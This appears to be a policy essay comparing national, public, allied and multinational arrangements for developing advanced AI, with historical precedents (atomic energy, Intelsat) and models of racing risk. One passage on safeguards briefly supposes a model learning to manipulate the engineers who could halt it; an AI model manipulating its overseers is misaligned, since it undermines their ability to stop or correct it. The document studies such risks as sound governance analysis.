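A civilian national project would answer to an agency outside the defence department, with its own budget and legal duties, and treat the armed forces as a customer. Gladstone's plan is civilian by this test, but it would still be strongly military in character, because Harris and Harris want the project to work with offensive operations against rival AI programmes from the start.

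The United States faced a similar choice after the Second World War, when Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, and War Department lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission of nine and a powerful administrator, with all of these posts open to serving officers. Robert Oppenheimer and some other leaders of the wartime project supported the bill at first. Many of the project's younger scientists disliked the bill's heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy and went to Washington to lobby against it. President Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that proposed five full-time civilian commissioners.

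An amended version of McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's atomic laboratories, factories and bombs. Civilians managed the research and the budget, and the armed forces could obtain a bomb only if the President ordered the Commission to hand it over. The government kept a monopoly on fissile material, although private contractors ran many of the plants.

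The military still had a lot of influence. A Military Liaison Committee followed the Commission's weapons work, and its objections could reach the President. The head of the division in charge of military applications had to be a serving officer. McMahon had wanted fairly open rules on scientific information, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 helped change the mood in Congress. The final law created a broad category of "restricted data" that stayed secret until the Commission released it. By the early 1960s the armed forces also held most of the bombs.

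Civilian control did not prevent the hydrogen bomb either. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed a crash programme to build one, but Truman went ahead in January 1950. The critics had an official place to make their case, but the President made the final decision.

A civilian agency could let military staff use an AI model without giving them the weights. It could then record their requests, refuse some of them and cut off access. A military project would lack this check, because the department that wanted to use the model would also control access to it. The atomic precedent is less encouraging about civilian products. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear power as a private industry that grew out of a weapons project, but American companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

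### The democratic case for public ownership

Some supporters of public ownership care much less about beating China. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in August 2026 that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets rejected them. They noted that frontier models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, while competitors give away models that are almost as good. The companies might therefore never make lasting profits, even though many people find their products useful.

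Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory under the oversight of Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict price rules. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Public models could be open to inspection, carry no advertising and train only on properly licensed data. One public programme could also avoid the waste of several companies training similar models.

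The laboratories Schneier and Sanders propose would have a very different purpose from Aschenbrenner's project. They want to make AI as useful as possible to society, and consider it fanciful and antisocial to pursue AGI to replace people. Their plan also depends on a market failure that had not happened by December 2026, since Anthropic had just listed its shares. Some commenters on the essay did not want taxpayers to rescue a bad investment. Another feared that the current administration would use public AI for authoritarian control. Congressional oversight would reduce that risk only if Congress was willing to confront the president.

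In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His broader objection, that a few private owners are setting the risks everyone else must live with, is stronger. He cites an Anthropic researcher who works on AI despite putting the chance that it will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

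In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the owners of nationalised AI companies should get nothing. He was replying to the many readers who thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to achieve it, although the Constitution requires compensation. He also worries that the companies are becoming part of the security state. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* describes Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. But confiscation could bring AI even closer to the security agencies, because the president would then direct both. Ackerman's proposal would need something like the separate laboratories that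 Schneier and Sanders propose.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government could make a centralised AGI project safer, though she does not say whether the United States should centralise development. Her plan would give people at several levels the power to stop the project. An engineer who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's audit and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would settle any remaining dispute. The President could also order a halt.

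Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board legal power to approve or forbid training and internal use. Most of its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks. She would adapt the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which require Senate confirmation and allow no more than three members from one party. Unlike hers, that board can only make recommendations. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee that considered the use of the bomb but were not full members of it.

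The technical teams would need the board's approval before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it more access to data or computers. Each time, they would have to show that the risk was acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete case of this kind for models far more capable than today's, so she expects the project to need pauses.

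Her other safeguards are meant to give the board reliable information and alternatives to racing. Technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, and also after large increases in computing power or whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Employees could dispute a safety decision anonymously through a representative. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Other staff would track rival countries' progress, prepare for diplomacy and develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI. The board would also limit how much research AI systems could do by themselves.

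A single project could set one standard for pausing, but foreign competitors could still put pressure on the board. The board would also judge only a system's technical safety and have no say in its strategic use. It could stop the project from training a model that nobody could control, but not prevent a president from misusing one that worked perfectly.

### Bureaucracy, talent and secrecy

The Manhattan Project supports the complaint that governments are slow. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000. His colleague Leo Szilard thought officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy again, so he thinks it should start early. Gladstone's answer is to leave the technical work to companies. That could preserve their speed, but officials would then depend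 on managers whose judgement they had doubted.

A state project might also commit the country to today's leading companies for too long. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recalls that some politicians wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility because its dominance seemed permanent, but then teenagers started to leave. Schneier and Sanders can point to American public research in spaceflight and nuclear power, which made major advances without competition between private firms. But those programmes had clearer technical goals than making AI useful to society, so their success is only modest evidence for a public AI laboratory.

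The project might also lose many of its best researchers. Schneier and Sanders would pay civil service salaries and let unhappy employees leave. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, which they treat as a security risk. Strict vetting could therefore exclude people the project needed. They consider government security clearances far too slow and suggest private background checks. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept secure sites and restrictions out of duty. Scientists did so during the Second World War, but AI researchers today disagree about whether they face a comparable emergency. Losing staff would matter less if AI was already doing most of the research. It would do the most damage at the start, when the merged project was trying to prove that it could work.

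Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, but supporters of a national project reply that the companies are already secretive. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government does not really know what happens in the laboratories. In a national project, overseers could talk to engineers directly instead of relying on what executives chose to tell them. Nobody could hide the existence of a project this large, because it would use too much electricity. Harris and Harris want as much transparency as possible, partly to win the trust of other countries. But they also want to restrict information about major decisions, and their own published report blacks out much of its discussion of how to slow China down.

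The value of secrecy depends on what it can protect. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asked which difficult step the United States could prevent China from reproducing, since some ways of improving AI systems have been fairly cheap and easy to develop. Hiding methods that China could soon discover would gain little time and would keep independent researchers from checking them. The case for guarding a model's weights is much stronger, because they take months to train and a thief can copy them in hours.

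## The case for a consortium of allied states

Congress, inspectors and a strong board might restrain a national project, but all of them would belong to the country that ran it. People elsewhere would have to trust that country with a technology that could leave them defenceless. Supporters of an allied consortium also want governments closely involved, but would make the leading country share its most important decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan with a draft treaty. It tentatively argues that such a project is the best feasible way to manage the arrival of superintelligence, but says that many of its details are probably wrong.

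### Reasons to include other governments

Forethought's plan has two main aims. The first is to give the consortium a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so that it can slow down or pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it. The second is to prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence.

The author also expects a coalition of democracies to be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single democracy. Each government would fear domination by the others, so it would demand checks on their power before joining. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want to than a randomly chosen leader. But this second argument works only if the median leader has the deciding vote, and in Forethought's design the United States would have most of the votes.

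If AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives this as a reason for several democracies to run the project under explicitly temporary arrangements. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the series argues that it would also be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

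Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared a private project, a national project and a US-led allied project on seven criteria. He ranked the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim to have settled the debate. His best argument is that allies and companies would want information before they contributed money, so officials would have to produce evidence and discuss it with people outside their own chain of command. In a secret national programme, one person could take a very risky decision without that discussion.

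### How Forethought's consortium would work

Nine countries would found the organisation, which the author calls "Intelsat for AGI". The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan and China could join later as ordinary members.

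Members would buy equity in the organisation and receive a share of its profits. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to help pay for successive training runs. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy these shares, but only countries would have votes.

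Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. This could exclude New Zealand, one of the founders. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1 per cent.

A country outside the consortium would be in good standing if it stopped training frontier models. Besides its equity, it would get cheap but restricted access to the consortium's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

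The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of setting up its own laboratory. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out, and it would own the resulting models. The extra spending should put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down later. It would also bring AGI closer, which the proposal accepts in exchange for giving the developers more control over when to stop.

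Members would agree not to train frontier models anywhere else, but the draft treaty allows exceptions. A member could carry out a training run of more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, if the organisation approved. Inspectors would have to verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate a meaningful amount of AI research. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the organisation could change the threshold as training methods improved.

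This exception would let members develop other useful AI, such as better forecasting tools, while the consortium kept control of the systems most likely to start an intelligence explosion. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two. Separating them may be very difficult, because a model good at programming and mathematics is also useful for AI research.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would also hold kill switches and separate pieces of the encrypted model weights, to stop the United States from taking everything for itself. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

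### Counting the votes

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, with votes allocated by equity, so the United States could make them alone with its majority stake. Forethought chose this arrangement hoping that allies can get most of the benefits of an international project through real influence over a few decisions, while the United States makes the rest quickly.

Under the draft treaty, those few decisions include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to hand the intellectual property to a private company. Members would also jointly set limits on the "model spec", the document that describes how a model should behave. These limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members would also decide who may join, which countries are in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and whether to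 amend the treaty.

Under the author's plan, each of these major decisions needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders must therefore agree, so any four could block a decision, however little equity they held. The United States could also block one on its own, because all the others together would never hold more than 48 per cent of the equity.

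It is less clear whether the two-thirds vote would restrain the United States. Companies can buy non-voting shares, which might or might not count towards the total used to calculate two-thirds.

| Equity that counts towards the total | Total | US share | Further votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, including shares without votes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Only equity with votes, if companies buy the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
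| The same, if the 10% for countries in good standing also has no votes | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If only voting equity counted and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would pass the two-thirds mark alone. Only the founders' rule would then restrain it, by requiring five of the other eight founders to agree. The United States would need a partner again if other countries bought slightly more than one percentage point of the equity for sale. But the organisation would sell the shares in stages, and if unsold shares did not count, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes.

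Counting all the equity would cause the opposite problem. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, and the other founders have only 15 between them. Until other countries bought shares or voted with the equity reserved for them, any ally with more than a third of a point could block a major decision.

The draft treaty ties votes to equity and gives companies no votes, but it does not specify which total applies. The author's summary of the plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which fits the first row of the table. The draft is also ambiguous about the equity reserved for countries in good standing. It makes influence over decisions a benefit of membership, so countries outside the organisation would probably receive only profits.

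A more serious problem is that the draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If only voting equity counted, the United States might be able to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight in what Forethought calls work in progress, and it is easy to fix. The allies would have to insist that the treaty include the founders' rule and apply it to any amendment.

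The list of major decisions also omits starting or stopping a training run. Adopting a general policy on safe development would require two-thirds of the votes, but the American majority would presumably apply it to each run. The draft does not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether the allies would have a say when the project first used a new model internally for AI research, which might start an intelligence explosion.

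### What happened with Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s, but it invited other countries to own one with it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. A report from Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field where the United States already led. Kennedy hoped that a system serving poorer countries would help keep them from becoming communist.

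The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network of satellites at medium altitude. The satellites needed expensive ground stations, and most telephone traffic was between America and Europe, so officials expected AT&T to neglect the developing world. The Defense Department wanted private ownership because it seemed faster, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. In 1962 Congress compromised by creating COMSAT, a private company with a public mission. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each received half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

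American officials committed to an international communications satellite system before consulting any other country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The countries signed temporary agreements in August 1964, two years after the United States passed its Communications Satellite Act.

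Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which officials estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. That share began at 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

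If all equity carried votes, Forethought's proposed AGI consortium would require the United States to win about the same share of its partners' votes as Intelsat did. In Intelsat, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the total vote, or about 31 per cent of the votes it did not hold. In the AGI consortium, it would need 14.7 of the other 48 percentage points, also about 31 per cent. The founders' rule would give the allies more protection than Intelsat's members had.

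Intelsat's members got a return on their investment, satellite service, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. Companies from member countries could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

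American control weakened after that, as the allies had intended. The temporary agreements required members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 per cent and phased out COMSAT's management role by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, but then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables. It had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. Rich countries gradually lost interest in supporting it, especially after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

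### How far the comparison holds

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes accept partners it could have excluded. It also shows that weighted voting can give the leader control and still leave its allies some influence. But the United States had particular reasons to share satellites. It wanted a propaganda victory, which it could not have won by imposing a system on other countries. It also needed those countries to reserve radio frequencies and to build ground stations or let Americans build them. An AGI would work without foreign users. For AI, the United States now depends on other countries mainly for chips. Forethought expects this to strengthen the allies' position, though it could also slow the negotiations.

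Military use is a more serious difference between Intelsat and an AGI project. A single AGI might both write commercial software and plan cyberattacks. In the 1960s, the armed forces built their own secret satellite systems, so the United States did not have to put its most sensitive communications under a shared board. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems.

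Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, which already trust each other with secrets, or giving only a few founding members full access to the technology. The first option would exclude the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose place in the chip industry gives the allies much of their bargaining power. Forethought also suggests that AI might eventually monitor the use of a shared model to detect military uses. That would make sharing easier, but states should not sign a treaty that depends on such monitoring until it works.

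The two cases also differ in who gains from waiting. In 1964 both sides expected America's lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise of new negotiations. The United States was happy to agree because it cared most about the early decisions. An intelligence explosion might instead widen America's lead every month. Under the draft treaty, the permanent rules could come as late as five years after AGI, when the United States might no longer need anything from its allies. The allies would be wise to get as much as possible into the first agreement.

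Governments had more control over satellites than they have over AI. The US government controlled the American rockets that launched them, and states had treated communications networks as strategic assets for at least half a century. Private companies, by contrast, own most AI chips and employ the researchers. Intelsat took two years to negotiate, and that may therefore be close to the fastest an AGI consortium could be negotiated once the United States had decided to create one.

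### An allied project without votes

Belfield thinks the United States would probably refuse any formal voting system. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and a mix of equal votes and votes based on financial contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund, and finds that any of them might produce deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. He therefore proposes a US-led partnership in which the American government makes the decisions after consulting its allies and the companies. He compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter program, in which several allies paid to develop a combat aircraft and the United States got first access to its most advanced features.

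The allies could negotiate terms before they joined, object to particular decisions and withdraw. Their threat to withdraw would be strong while the project needed their money, chips and staff, but much weaker once it had a model that could replace the staff and earn the money. Belfield's partnership would share costs and some benefits, but the United States would have final control, so it is closer to a national project with foreign investors.

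Its main advantage over Forethought's consortium is that governments could start small. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and the Netherlands or France would agree on a pilot in which they order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster. Belfield compares this, with reservations, to CERN, whose members approved its increasingly large and expensive particle accelerators one at a time.

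Private and other national projects could join once the partnership was working well. Belfield would let them train frontier models, but chip companies would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else for a while. Other developers could buy these chips when the partnership moved on to the next generation. This might be easier to accept than Forethought's training ban, but it would have much the same effect on a company that could not buy the chips.

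Member countries could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, the consortium could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, somewhat as a central plant sends enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would then check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or even decades to build. The gradual approach lets governments learn from mistakes before they spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It is much less useful if AGI arrives soon, because the partnership might still be running its pilot when a company reaches AGI.

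### A project without the United States

The proposals by Forethought and Belfield need American consent. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that other countries could build frontier AI without it. Their Oxford memo is for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. Suppliers of American or Chinese models can cut off bridge powers that rely on them, copy their data or raise prices, but bridge powers that avoid those models may fall behind economically and militarily.

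The bridge powers would pool their computers, share the high cost of cleaning and labelling data, and try to bring researchers home. They would concentrate the work in a few shared facilities and look for better methods instead of trying to match American spending. The memo cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came fairly close to the best at lower cost. It also suggests that a public project could attract customers by specialising in reliable AI, since organisations such as hospitals and banks need to trust a system before they use it widely.

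The United States has far more computing power than its allies. The memo's figures for October 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips, give the United States 1,079,000, China 231,000 and the other members of the G7 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If all five opened on time, they would have roughly half as many chips as the United States had in October 2025. In practice, they would also have to buy the chips from American companies, so a project intended to escape dependence on the United States would need Washington's permission to start.

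The memo's evidence on talent is weaker than it appears. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left years ago for American companies. They might return for good salaries, an inspiring mission and enough computers, but their birthplace alone is little evidence of whether they would.

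A project without the United States would be much more affordable if the lower of two cost projections is right. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which would rise to about $38 billion in 2030 at their assumed growth rate. Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Even at the lower figure, the project would also have to pay for many experiments and several training runs. The lower figure would also weaken the argument that frontier AI will soon be too expensive for a single company or country.

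The memo recommends that member states oversee the project but leave its managers free to act quickly. It lets the founders decide how to share costs, licences and profits, and it does not propose voting rules. This is sensible advice for a research partnership, but it does not settle who would control a system that became militarily decisive.

Success would also have a different effect from the one Forethought wants. The bridge powers would stop depending on the United States and China, and their citizens would have more say over the models they used. But the world would have another frontier project competing with the existing ones, and nobody would have a monopoly that made it easier to pause. The blueprint is therefore more convincing as a plan for sovereignty than as a way to slow a dangerous race. Even partial success could be useful, because the members would have better data, more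 experts and a stronger position in later negotiations.

### Merging the laboratories

Older proposals often take CERN as their model. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development and share the benefits among themselves. The proposal did not address how to make the moratorium politically possible. Forethought's plan partly addresses this problem by starting with nine countries and offering other countries money and access if they stay out of the race.

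CERN is an awkward model for an AGI project because it does basic research, while Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Members of an AGI project would argue about profits and access, and Intelsat had rules for both.

A merger of laboratories came up again in October 2026. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that the account came from two people who knew what he had said at the meeting. His remarks were not a formal company strategy.

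Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) describes one proposal for an international inspection agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of computing power worldwide. OpenAI had publicly suggested such an agency in May 2023.

Altman called another proposal the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had talked about an AI version of CERN about ten years earlier. According to Inc. Russia, in Altman's version the large laboratories would merge or work under a single organisation, which would supply models to participating countries.

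The last was the "Eliezer plan", which Altman named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, a single developer would use self-improving AI to become so rich and powerful that it could deprive everyone else of chips. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

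Altman reportedly preferred the inspection agency, which would leave companies in charge of training. He also told employees that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, and the company plans to choose an approach within a year. This is a bad sign for a consortium that would need a company like OpenAI as a willing contractor.

The accounts of the Demis plan do not explain who would own the merged organisation or whether countries would have votes. It would be an allied consortium if states owned it and could stop a release, but a private monopoly with governments as customers if they only received its models. In the second case, governments would have little more control than they have now.

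OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they expect to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The three companies would remain separate competitors, so the plan only slightly resembles the merger idea, although Infobae describes it as a smaller version. Meta and Nvidia oppose the authority because they think it would protect the largest laboratories from smaller firms.

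### Bureaucracy and unequal membership

The main concerns in Forethought's plan are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that it might make decisions slowly or badly, and that it might concentrate more power than a well-regulated private industry would. An international bureaucracy might fall behind its competitors, or handle AI so incompetently that it lost control of a system that a better-run project would have contained. Giving more governments access could also make the technology harder to secure.

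Letting the United States make most decisions would reduce bureaucracy but also the allies' ability to prevent an abuse. Requiring allied support for more decisions would protect the allies better but give the project more chances to stall. Intelsat's rule of lowering the voting threshold after 60 days is one possible compromise. It suits budgets and launches, where delay is usually the main danger. For the release of a dangerous model, members might prefer that the project wait if they are deadlocked.

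The author admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but fears that a wider group would never reach an agreement. The founding group would exclude India, Brazil and every African country. The equity reserved for countries in good standing would give them some of the profits. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive an equal share of less than 0.03 per cent, plus an amount based on its population. That could still be a great deal of money if AGI transformed the economy. But the equity would give them no say in what the AI did, and under the draft treaty the voting founders would decide which countries stayed in good standing.

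## Which controller would take fewer dangerous risks

Risk tolerance is how much harm an actor will accept in exchange for a gain. It depends partly on temperament and partly on who gets hurt. A company, a government and a group of governments might agree on exactly how dangerous an AI system was and still disagree about releasing it, because each would suffer a different share of the damage.

### Who bears the loss

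Suppose, for illustration, that a new system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The world's expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage, or $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. A state that would suffer a quarter of the damage has an expected loss of $25 billion.

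| Who decides | Most it could lose | Expected loss at 0.1% | Highest chance of disaster it would accept for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1% |
| A state bearing a quarter of the damage | $25 trillion | $25 billion | 0.04% |
| Allies bearing 40% of it together | $40 trillion | $40 billion | 0.025% |
| Someone who counts everybody's losses | $100 trillion | $100 billion | 0.01% |

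If release would bring in $10 billion, the company would go ahead and the state would not. Fines and lawsuits can make a company more careful about smaller accidents, but they do little to prevent a disaster this large, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage. This is a good reason to give a government a veto over what companies release.

The state's caution disappears if the system is also a weapon. Suppose the system would give the state a military lead that its leaders value at $30 billion. That is more than the $25 billion the state expects to lose, so it releases the system, even though the expected loss to the world is still $100 billion. A state that only regulated the company would make the same calculation and allow the release, so its veto would fail when the military most wanted the system.

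A group of allies that bore 40 per cent of the damage would expect to lose $40 billion, so a lead worth $30 billion to the leading state would no longer justify the risk. But if the lead was worth another $12 billion to the other members, the group would gain $42 billion, more than its expected loss, and would go ahead. Sharing control makes states more careful only if it adds more harm than gain to the calculation. This is most likely when part of the leading state's advantage would come at its partners' expense, because the group as a whole gains nothing when one member gets ahead of another.

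Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the example above, a state would accept a 10 per cent risk only if it valued the military lead at $2.5 trillion or more. A government that believed the winner would dominate the world might easily value it that highly.

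Real decision-makers do not follow this arithmetic closely. Executives have to live in the world they endanger, and a president may care more about the next election than about a quarter of the world's losses. Rendall and his co-authors also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. An official who sees no chance of disaster will approve the system no matter how much of the damage the country would bear.

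The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments are typically more patient than companies and that fewer AGI projects would mean fewer reckless releases, but it gives no evidence for the claim about patience. It also predicts that state control would replace a race between companies with one between governments that have a history of distrust and occasional war, which could easily cancel the benefit.

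### Racing to the Precipice

Competition can make even careful developers take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

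Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally skilled, and the one that takes the fewest precautions usually wins.

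The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduced its safety by a tiny amount, ε, would increase its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

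*s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If μ and *e* are both 1, for example, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster and five teams have an 80 per cent chance.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks to compensate. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it cuts its precautions just enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a larger lead makes the winner safer.

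With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. Teams are safest when they know nothing, but full information can be safer than partial information if enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the rows where *e* = 0.5. Adding teams can also help when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams it is less likely that all of them are weak.

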